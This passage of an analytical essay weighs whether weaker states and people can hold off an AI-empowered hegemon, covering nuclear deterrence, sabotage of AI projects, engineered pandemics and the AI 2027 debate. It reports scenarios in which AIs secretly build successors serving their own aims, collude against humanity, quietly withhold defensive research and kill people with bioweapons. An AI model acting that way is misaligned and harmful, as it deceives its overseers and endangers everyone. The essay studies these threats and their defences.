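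Critics doubted from the start that a French president would order a nuclear strike, because firing at Soviet cities after a limited attack would have invited the complete destruction of France. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, likely to become obsolete and lacking in credibility. French doctrine cannot prove that a president would retaliate, but it makes it risky for an enemy to assume that one wouldn't. France deliberately leaves its "vital interests" undefined, so an enemy can't tell how far it can safely go. France also reserves the option of a single nuclear warning strike to show that the conflict has changed in nature.

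Nuclear threats are less believable when the attack is small. The Ministère des Armées relies on conventional forces to keep an enemy from getting around the deterrent "from below". A hegemon with superior AI could get around the deterrent this way by, for example, buying up a state's suppliers, placing hidden access in its power grid and winning over its voters, without taking any step that justified nuclear war. Winter-Levy replies that sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed states. That record is reassuring about today's methods, but no state has yet faced a rival with a large lead in AI.

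Most holders also cannot afford an independent deterrent. Warheads need tritium, a gas that decays by half every 12 years, so France runs a national program to replace it. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) described the financial and scientific effort as unequaled on the continent. The first of France's next generation of missile submarines will not sail until 2036.

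Macron also said that independence "cannot be solitude". Even France, which has done more than any other state to be able to defend itself alone, sees military value in a coalition. It wants European partners to help with missile detection, air defense and long-range conventional weapons, which would protect it against attacks below the nuclear threshold. It also plans to sometimes disperse nuclear-capable aircraft across allied territory to make an enemy's calculations harder. Britain, Germany and seven other countries have shown interest.

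The partners get less certainty in return, because France will share neither the decision to use its weapons nor the definition of its vital interests. Macron also refuses to give a strict guarantee, which he thinks would lower the nuclear threshold and make France more predictable. This reduces the danger of chain-ganging but leaves the partners with the doubt that Gallois had about the United States. According to Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, France has acknowledged since 1972 that events abroad can affect its vital interests, but its attempts to discuss this with European partners after the Cold War often achieved little.

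### Finding the weapons

Macron ordered more warheads partly because rivals' defenses are improving. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) calls this the first increase in the French arsenal since 1992. In the earlier example, if the attacker's defenses stopped 90% of warheads instead of half, only six of the 60 would get through, and the state would need 100 at sea to land ten. Like Jervis's invulnerable state, a hegemon with such defenses could attack others more safely.

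A hegemon could also destroy the weapons before anyone fires them, which strategists call counterforce. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that this was becoming feasible. Their Belfer Center summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one submarine-launched American warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. The table applies these figures to 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently and that no missile leaves its silo before the attack arrives.

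| Warheads fired at each silo | Silos left at 9% accuracy | Silos left at 90% accuracy | Chance that none is left at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

Better accuracy turns a hopeless attack into a nearly successful one. But even with 600 warheads, the attacker has an 18% chance of leaving at least one silo intact, and it also faces submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press concluded that strong countries could still protect their arsenals while weaker ones would struggle. Whether that matters depends on how much damage an attacker will accept. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that losing even a few cities is too much. US policy, however, has long assumed a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

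Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and recent research suggests that AI will not soon change this. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that might expose them and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a state can use improved underwater sensors to protect its own submarines as well as to hunt others'. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick's view that these submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

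France has less margin for error than a country with many submarines on patrol. If a rival has an independent 10% chance of tracking each submarine, it has a 10% chance of tracking a force with one at sea, but only a 0.1% chance of tracking all the submarines in a force with three at sea. A single breakthrough in detection could expose all three at once, and extra submarines would then help much less.

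In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to help build the equipment used to search for submarines as well as interpret its data. AI could lower engineering costs enough to make large constellations of radar and laser satellites affordable, along with underwater drones to follow any submarine the satellites found. Winter-Levy is skeptical because searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could use decoys and jamming. A rival would also notice such a construction program and have time to respond, but might not notice a sudden improvement in how AI interpreted existing data.

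Missile launchers on trucks are probably easier targets for AI, which can search satellite images far faster than human analysts. But states have cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving, and a state with a weaker AI can use all of them. Some of these measures would make accidents more likely, as would authorizing junior officers to launch missiles if an attack cuts off their superiors.

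The networks that carry launch orders are harder to assess. AISI's Zero Energy tests make AI-assisted cyberattacks on them a more serious worry. But AISI could repeat its attack a dozen times, while a government can't safely rehearse on a rival's nuclear network because the rival might mistake this for the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

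### Stopping the missiles

In nuclear deterrence, a weak state's security depends on being able to attack, so better defenses can make it less secure. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which gives the hegemon a defense multiplier of 0.1 against retaliation. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the multiplier would rise to 10, and a smaller state could not restore its deterrent by building more missiles at the old price.

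The example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall is hard to justify from the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. Research, development and administration made up about 50% to 70% of their spending, so removing all of it would make their products two or three times cheaper. The rest of the fall would have to come from large savings in manufacturing. Pimpale expects some of these savings, because much of the price of parts reflects research and testing.

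Even if an interceptor cost the same as a missile, a small nuclear power would be at a disadvantage, because a hegemon with ten times its resources could afford several interceptors for every missile. These might not be enough, since missiles can carry decoys and arrive together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Missile defense could therefore make the smallest nuclear arsenals ineffective long before it threatened the largest.

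How fast each side can adapt may matter more than the eventual balance. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first US Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and warns that defenders on such schedules may be unable to keep up if AI greatly speeds up science. A state could then lose its deterrent for several years even if it knew how to repair it. Its rival would still have to risk its own people's lives on an untested plan, and Winter-Levy thinks doubts about the plan would restrain most leaders. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* similarly describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, though it finds the will to retaliate harder to demonstrate on an ally's behalf.

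### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that feared that a rival's AI would neutralize its nuclear deterrent could try to stop the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that built a superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and might put everyone in danger if it didn't. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. They would start by spying on it, then interfere covertly, and finally threaten or carry out open attacks on its data centers. A state that expects this should not bid for dominance.

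The plan assumes that rivals can see a bid for dominance coming, that the AI project behind it is vulnerable to sabotage, and that both sides know which actions would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think large data centers are hard to hide and costly to protect. To keep a crisis under control, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build major data centers away from cities, and allow some form of inspection.

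If deterrence fails, nuclear retaliation could destroy an attacker's cities, while sabotage under MAIM would destroy a developer's data center or delay its work by some months. Suppose rivals have an 80% chance of noticing a developer's bid for dominance and a 70% chance of stopping one they notice. They would stop 56% of bids, so a developer that can try three times would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. A determined developer may therefore keep trying unless its rivals also threaten further punishment.

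AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* disputes the assumption that states can detect a rival's bid for superintelligence. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, such a bid may look like ordinary commercial research. Suppose five of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and spies correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag about 14 projects, nine or ten of them wrongly. Sabotaging every flagged project would start many needless conflicts, while waiting for more evidence could let a real bid succeed.

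Waiting is particularly dangerous because, Pimpale argues, sabotage works only if the lagging state acts before the gap is large. After that, the developer would already have a model it could copy elsewhere, so an attack on the buildings would come too late. A red line therefore has to be early enough for sabotage to work but late enough for states to tell a bid for dominance from normal progress, and there may be no such point. A treaty limiting the dangerous projects would avoid this problem, but Pimpale thinks the leading state would have little reason to sign.

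Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the threats would produce stability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no capable state would passively watch a rival turn an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They want to turn this existing impulse toward sabotage into deterrence through agreed measures. Their argument is a good reason to discuss rules before a crisis, but it does not show that the threats would deter anyone, since states can have a strong motive for sabotage and still fail to detect a project in time.

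Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, question whether a lead in AI would bring dominance. The United States was far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. It also had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but didn't use that advantage to disarm its rival. If a lagging state's nuclear weapons remain secure, it can tolerate a rival's lead more easily and has less need for sabotage. If it expects to lose them, it has to act while they can still deter the leader from retaliating. MAIM therefore supplements nuclear deterrence more than it replaces it.

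Few holders could threaten sabotage alone. A holder would need spies good enough to recognize a dangerous project, the means to disrupt it and enough military power to survive the response. The United States and China are the clearest candidates, and perhaps a few other nuclear powers could do it. A company that threatened to sabotage a state's data center would invite arrest or attack, and a private citizen with a capable AI would be in an even weaker position.

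Other holders could still benefit if one state's sabotage stopped a bid for dominance. Each state capable of sabotage would then be tempted to let another take the risk of retaliation. Holders without this ability would depend on the judgment of states that might want the same dominance for themselves. A state's deterrent also does not protect its citizens from a hegemon within their own government. If a small group used AI to seize power in Paris, France's nuclear-armed submarines would help protect that group from foreign intervention.

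## Engineered pathogens and the case for a central protector

In the earlier cases, the feared attacker was stronger than the holder. With engineered diseases, a few people with little money might be able to kill millions, and even the strongest government could be among their victims. Some writers conclude that holders facing such weapons need a hegemon, because nobody weaker could stop every attacker.

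### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

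The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed if a bomb had required only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A biological weapon could be much harder to make than such a bomb and still be a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a deadly enough disease, a single successful team could kill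 billions.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the share is one in a million, and people who gain the ability to cause a catastrophe are otherwise typical, the chance that at least one of them is willing to do so is 1% when 10,000 people have the ability, 63% when a million do, and almost 100% when ten million do. Giving everyone a capable AI could quickly increase the number of people with that ability.

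Threats of punishment would not deter such people. Bostrom therefore considers preventive policing, which would require close surveillance of everyone, together with global governance to keep any state from opting out. In one illustration, people wear tags with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. A superpower dominant enough to impose such measures on everyone else would, in theory, meet the need for global governance.

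Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on this remedy. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

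### The argument for a hegemon

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further than Bostrom and suggests that concentrated power is both necessary and "probably ok". Its argument, combined with Bostrom's account, has six premises.

1. Advanced technology will let small groups cause a catastrophe.
2. Some people who gain this ability will use it, whatever the punishment.
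3. No affordable defense will keep the damage tolerable.
4. The only remaining protection is to stop everyone from acquiring or using the weapons.
5. Only an authority much stronger than everyone else can do that.
6. Such an authority would be less dangerous than the weapons.

If all six are true, holders need a hegemon. The first three are empirical claims about technology and people, and the fourth follows from the third. The fifth is an empirical claim about institutions. The sixth depends partly on evidence about how rulers behave and partly on how one weighs the risk of mass death against the risk of permanent subjection.

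The post supports the third premise by arguing that defenders have to prepare for every threat, while an attacker can concentrate on a kind of weapon they have neglected. It supports the sixth by arguing that advanced AI would make it very cheap to give everyone a good life, so only a few of the rulers would need to care about the public. Those few could protect the public by threatening to use their own weapons against other rulers who tried to abandon it.

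This last step undermines the case for a central protector. Rulers who restrain one another with catastrophic weapons are in the same kind of standoff that the post considers too dangerous for the wider world, but with fewer participants. A reply beneath the post points out that people have urges both to dominate and to help others. It argues that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that cheap offensive weapons would preserve that influence. But a peasant could aim a gun at a particular knight, whereas a contagious disease would spread among the peasants too, and the ruler would probably have better protection.

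### How far biology favors the attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, supports the first premise only in part. One AI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But evidence that AI helps people do the practical work is mixed, and some experts think that getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures would still be too hard for most novices. Researchers also face legal limits on testing this directly. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published five months later, states more firmly that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance, and cites controlled trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific training.

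Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the research organization RAND, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which concludes that attackers currently have the advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes the study's reasons. Diseases spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines, and an attack costs far less than preparing for one. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and new variants, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders' one advantage is that they can work openly, with more money and better facilities, and that advantage may shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

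These comparisons do not give a defense multiplier, because they set the cost of one attack against the cost of protecting the world from every disease. That protection would also save lives in ordinary epidemics, so much of the spending would be worthwhile even without an attacker. Most of the attackers' advantages are over vaccines and drugs, which defenders usually have to design for a particular disease. But clean indoor air helps protect against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified.

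*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that attackers have the advantage in biology. It recommends spreading defense-dominant technology widely while withholding technology that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. AI is hard to sort this way because the same model may help design a vaccine and a weapon. Withholding may also come too late. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that rated 23% of the best AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A hegemon would have to recover or outlaw software that people around the world already have.

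### Armor for the sheep

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) discusses a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He argues that top-down defenses are dangerous against such an enemy, because a powerful AI could take them over and use them to attack. He thinks defense should rely more on measures that "armor the sheep" and less on efforts to "hunt down all the wolves".

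The essay estimates that three defenses could together reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would reduce transmission by a factor of 4. Sensors that told people within hours that they were infected, so they could isolate, would reduce it by a factor of 3. Generally strengthening the immune system in the airways would reduce it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

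If each case of a disease infects 15 other people, roughly as with measles, a single case can lead to about 760,000 new infections in the fifth round of transmission. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would lower the number infected by each case to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out. An attacker who infected 1,000 people directly would then cause about 5,000 more infections. A tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would not be enough, because each case would still infect 1.5 people and the outbreak would grow.

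Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, but they may prevent many of the same infections. Suppose 12 of the 15 infections from each case happen in public buildings and three happen at home. Clean air in public buildings reduces the 12 to 0.75, for a total of 3.75, which is Buterin's fourfold reduction. Early warning makes people stay at home, which reduces the 12 to two, for a total of five, which is his threefold reduction. Both measures together nearly eliminate public infections, but the three at home remain, so the total is about 3.1. Stronger immunity lowers it only to 2.1. Each measure alone has the effect Buterin expects, yet together they reduce transmission about sevenfold instead of 18-fold. Filters at home would recover some of the difference.

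Adoption matters just as much. The table assumes that the three effects multiply, that each measure covers the same share of people or indoor spaces, and that everyone mixes freely.

| Share covered by each measure | New infections per case, if originally 15 | New infections per case, if originally 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 0.22 |
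| 100% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

About 97% of people would need all three kinds of protection to stop the more contagious disease, and slightly more than half would need them to stop the less contagious one. Such protection could therefore work well against many diseases without reaching everyone, but an attacker who can choose or alter the disease may not pick one of those.

Buterin offers the three factors as rough illustrations, and the early-warning factor may be the least certain. It depends on whether people can and will isolate themselves, and on whether the sensors recognize a new disease. Common tests look for known genetic sequences, so Buterin wants equipment that reads whatever sequences are in the environment. War on the Rocks warns that adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance built for natural diseases.

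Other sources support the basic approach. Bengio and colleagues think that reducing indoor transmission and developing drugs that work against many viruses could probably lower the risk at least partly. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research, says the technologies for a strong defense are largely available but nobody has yet combined them into one system. The harder problem may be getting people to pay for these defenses before an attack. In a discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defenses.

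### What a holder can buy alone

Anyone who can afford a good mask and a home air filter can use them without asking other people to do the same. Their value depends on how long the outbreak lasts. If each exposure carries a 10% risk of infection, someone without protection has an 88% chance of catching the disease over 20 exposures. A mask that cuts the risk per exposure to 1% lowers that chance to 18%. But if a longer outbreak brings 100 exposures, the wearer's chance rises to 63%. Private protection delays infection, and other people's behavior largely determines whether the outbreak ends first. The wearer also has to learn about the outbreak early, and needs food and electricity from people who may be ill.

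Ventilation in offices and schools, sensors that monitor a city, and isolation of infected people all depend on collective decisions. A filter in a shared building protects visitors who didn't pay for it, which encourages people to leave the expense to others. Governments can address this with building codes and subsidies, as they do for fire safety. This requires cooperation within a country but not a ruler over all countries.

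Uneven protection could increase the danger. In The Course Correct, Countryland built walls that made it safer for Stateground to use its pathogens. Armor could have the same effect if a hegemon equipped all its own people and only half of the people elsewhere had protection. The more contagious disease would die out in the hegemon's territory, where each case would cause 0.83 new infections, but spread rapidly elsewhere, where each case would cause 5.2. The Course Correct says that readily available vaccines and treatments would make a successful pandemic harder to cause, but argues that defensive technology is unlikely to do much to stop great powers from using pathogens as weapons. It recommends more investment in the political institutions that maintain alliances and investigate threats.

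Widespread protection could restrain a hegemon even if it is imperfect. Buterin argues that an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail should deter it. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* applies a similar idea to US policy on biological threats. Such deterrence works only on attackers who weigh gains against losses. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might attack anyway, though protection would still reduce deaths.

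### Policing without a single ruler

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario Buterin criticized, agrees that armor is better when it is available. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because it isn't practical to give everyone body armor. He would choose between armor and policing case by case.

The comparison with murder is useful but leaves out the scale of the harm. Police fail to prevent many murders, and society survives because each murderer usually kills few people. Even if police stopped 99% of attempts to start a catastrophic pandemic, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts got through. Armor would make such a failure less deadly, and policing would reduce the number of attacks the armor had to withstand, so there is good reason to have both.

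Police also manage without a world ruler, working under national laws while independent governments cooperate across borders. Police need a good enough chance of detecting a plot. Attackers who care about consequences weigh the penalty against the prize, as a state facing French nuclear weapons would, but a plotter caught in time also loses the prize. If the prize is worth 50 and the penalty is 100, a chance of capture just above one third is enough to deter a plotter, whereas it would have to be above one half if the plotter kept the prize.

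Detecting a plot is sometimes easier than it looks, because the attackers have to stay hidden at every step and defenders may need to notice only one. This "attacker's dilemma" reverses the familiar argument that attackers need only one success. If each of 20 steps independently carries a 10% risk of exposure, investigators have an 88% chance of discovering the plot. Discovery before the attack can stop even people whom no penalty would deter.

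AI could weaken this protection by replacing accomplices. If each member of a conspiracy has a 5% chance of giving it away, a group of 20 has a 64% chance of exposure, while a group of two has only a 10% chance. The company that runs an AI can watch for dangerous requests, so it is in effect another potential informer. The company cannot watch when someone runs an open model on a private machine, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards from such models.

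Some checks therefore have to apply outside the AI. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends several layers, including enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and improving disease surveillance and the ability to trace an attack to its source. CGSR considers timely detection and attribution central to deterrence because states and terrorists would probably use biological weapons secretly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access to biological data, so that mainly legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Bostrom accepts that background checks and a few closely monitored DNA suppliers could give partial protection, but points out that such measures fail if the necessary ingredients are available everywhere.

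These measures restrict what holders can do without requiring close surveillance of everyone. States must cooperate, though, because a plotter turned away by one country's suppliers could order from another's. Kokotajlo favors governing advanced AI through international coordination, which would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thinks this could work even if attack is generally easier than defense. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that the council's five permanent members can each veto action against themselves or their allies.

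A veto would be especially damaging here because an aspiring hegemon might well have one. The hegemon would have reason to support controls on everyone else, since a terrorist's pathogen could kill its people too. But unless inspectors could also enter its laboratories, the controls that protected holders from terrorists would leave it as the only actor with biological weapons.

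## The AI 2027 dispute over whether weaker AIs can hold off the strongest

Buterin's ideas about armor against disease are part of a wider dispute over whether second-best AIs could protect people from the best one. The dispute began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. OpenBrain's AIs take over its research, and one secretly designs a successor that serves the AI's own aims. The successor and its Chinese counterpart later agree to replace themselves with a single AI, Consensus-1. It runs a fast-growing robot economy and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the developers slow down and humans stay in control.

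The dominant power in AI 2027 is an AI that nobody controls, and some of the arguments about it don't apply to a person who commands an obedient AI. For example, Kokotajlo objects to Buterin's idea of a personal AI loyal to its user because nobody in the scenario learns to make AIs loyal to anyone. Lukas Finnveden, who joined the discussion, expects several disloyal AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. But if every AI obeys its holder, two companies' AIs will cooperate only if the companies do.

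Most of the other arguments also apply to a human hegemon, which could use a lead of a few months, absorb its rivals, supply everyone else's defenses and build an enormous army. Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison, warning that a few AI executives and the US president could become a "junta" by making AIs loyal to themselves.

### Buterin's program for easier defense

Buterin had been working on the subject since *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to be more selective about which technologies to speed up. He calls his program "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means developing protective technology faster than harmful technology, without giving more power to a central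 authority.

His model is Switzerland. As Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, summarizes the argument, mountains made it hard for Swiss communities to attack one another or for outsiders to attack them, so power stayed local. The follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), argues more generally that decentralized and democratic politics does best where defense is easy, and that where defense is hard, the likely result is a period of war followed by rule by the strongest.

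However, Switzerland is a poor example of standing alone, because the Swiss cantons were allies who had promised to defend one another. The mountains probably made that promise easier to keep. Easy defense and a coalition both helped the Swiss, as they have helped Ukraine.

Buterin's program also requires people to cooperate to fund it. He wants defenses that no company controls, which rules out many of the usual ways to make money from them. He has therefore spent years designing ways to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. In one, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of others. Without an arrangement like this, buck-passing could leave the open-source vaccine or the secure operating system unfunded.

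The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. His critics said his plan might work if powerful AI were fifty years away, but it could be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI, perhaps including the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. But the pause would require a global agreement, and it would only delay the problem, since he expects that whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

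### Giving AI to both sides

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin accepts the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

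Buterin expects the risk of partial failure to deter a powerful AI, but whether it would depends on how good the AI's present position is. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to the AI, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. If its present position is worth 80, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it expects rivals to overtake it soon, so that its present position is worth only 10, any chance above 10% is enough.

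In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two rogue AIs are in this second position. They expect the United States to outgrow them, so they are willing to risk destruction, and they use the threat of war to bargain for a share of outer space. A human ruler who could stay rich and safe without fighting would be easier to deter. But a human may also want less than total control, so a hegemon that attacked 20 countries and conquered only 19 might still be delighted.

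Buterin says that his defenses can save more than a small group of hobbyists only under three conditions.

1. Local authorities run physical security, and the hegemon does not control all of them.
2. The hegemon cannot hack every other country's or city's defenses at once.
3. The hegemon does not control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

A holder can contribute to each of these but cannot achieve any of them alone. A city can keep its own police and buy its drones from a local maker, but it can't make other cities do the same. Buterin worries that governments will get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as the American company Palantir. Finnveden also doubts that police forces could resist a national army. He suggests that the army itself could buy AI from several companies, so that no single system commands every unit. Only a national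 government could arrange that, and Kokotajlo expects it not to, because the extra trouble would slow it down in a race with China.

The second condition depends on holders having different defenses. Suppose 20 cities protect themselves separately, and the hegemon has an independent 50% chance of hacking each one. The chance that it hacks all 20 is about one in a million. If the cities all use the same system with the same flaws, that chance rises to 50%. Each city has a 50% chance of being hacked in both cases, so different defenses can protect the group from being hacked all at once without making any one city safer. A holder could therefore meet Buterin's condition and still be hacked.

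Buterin expects software to become much harder to hack if good bug-finding AI is openly available, because developers could then find dangerous flaws before releasing their code. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to the view that AI will greatly help attackers but not defenders. However, it doesn't show that weaker AI holders could secure their software if the dominant power kept the best bug-finding AI to itself.

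For the third condition, Buterin would like everyone to have a personal filter but thinks a smaller number might be enough. If a few decisions matter most, the people who make them, including politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies, need protection first. Protecting them is more practical than equipping a whole electorate, but it makes ordinary holders' safety depend on these few people and on their having filters that the hegemon did not supply.

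### Who builds the defenses

Kokotajlo's main reply is that there may be no friendly second-best AI to hold off the strongest one. He expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American projects merge. The US government also prepares to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A government could concentrate AI this way even if the AIs were loyal, either deliberately, to dominate others, or accidentally, while trying to win a race.

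The AI researcher Abram Demski adds that in the scenario, AIs produce all the defensive technology, and the best AIs are all on one side. They could avoid inventing a defense that would stop their takeover, or deliver a version that doesn't work. Demski doubts that having more companies would solve this, because even hundreds would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If the AIs were obedient, similar training would not make rival companies' AIs allies, but it could still give them the same blind spots.

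Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, thinks an AI would have trouble hiding such sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI left out a good idea that it should have found and the experts had listed, the staff would have reason to be suspicious and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo answers that a hostile AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that threatened it. Outsiders would disagree about whether this was sabotage or just a choice they wouldn't have made.

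Davidson's check is weaker against a human hegemon. His example assumes that the people who compare the lists also control the AI. A customer who notices a strange gap in a supplier's products can't retrain the supplier's model, and can buy elsewhere only if someone else sells a good alternative.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build the defenses in time even if they could. He asks why no AI was ready to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before cases appeared. He made a similar point about Covid-19.

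Kokotajlo also raises an objection about size. He accepts that good defenses could prevent a sudden and total victory. But he argues that even if France's power grid and networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones made in both the United States and China.

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than these exchanges suggest. Kokotajlo accepts that building a single AI hegemon is not the only path, that opposing open models carries its own risks, and that slower progress would leave more room for defenses. Buterin says that defense is unrealistic in exactly the case where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up. They disagree mainly about how likely that case is, and so about how far behind a defender can be and still survive.

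### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose if their AIs were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the period of fastest progress. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because an AI takeover would need a lot of physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the leading companies into one project.

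The scenario's numbers partly support both of them. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AIs make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that rate, a rival six months behind lacks research that would once have taken about 26 years, and it might not recognize the weapons it faced. But the robot economy that builds those weapons doubles only about once a year, so a six-month head start gives the leader about 1.4 times as many factories as an otherwise equal rival.

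For a holder with a tenth of the hegemon's resources, a production lag of this kind would raise the multiplier it needs from 10 to about 14. If factories doubled every two months instead, the multiplier would have to be 80. At the slower rate, most of France's disadvantage in Kokotajlo's example comes from starting out smaller, and it would have that disadvantage even if its AI were as good as the hegemon's. A research lag is harder to put into the model, because a new kind of weapon can make the old defenses worthless and change the multiplier.

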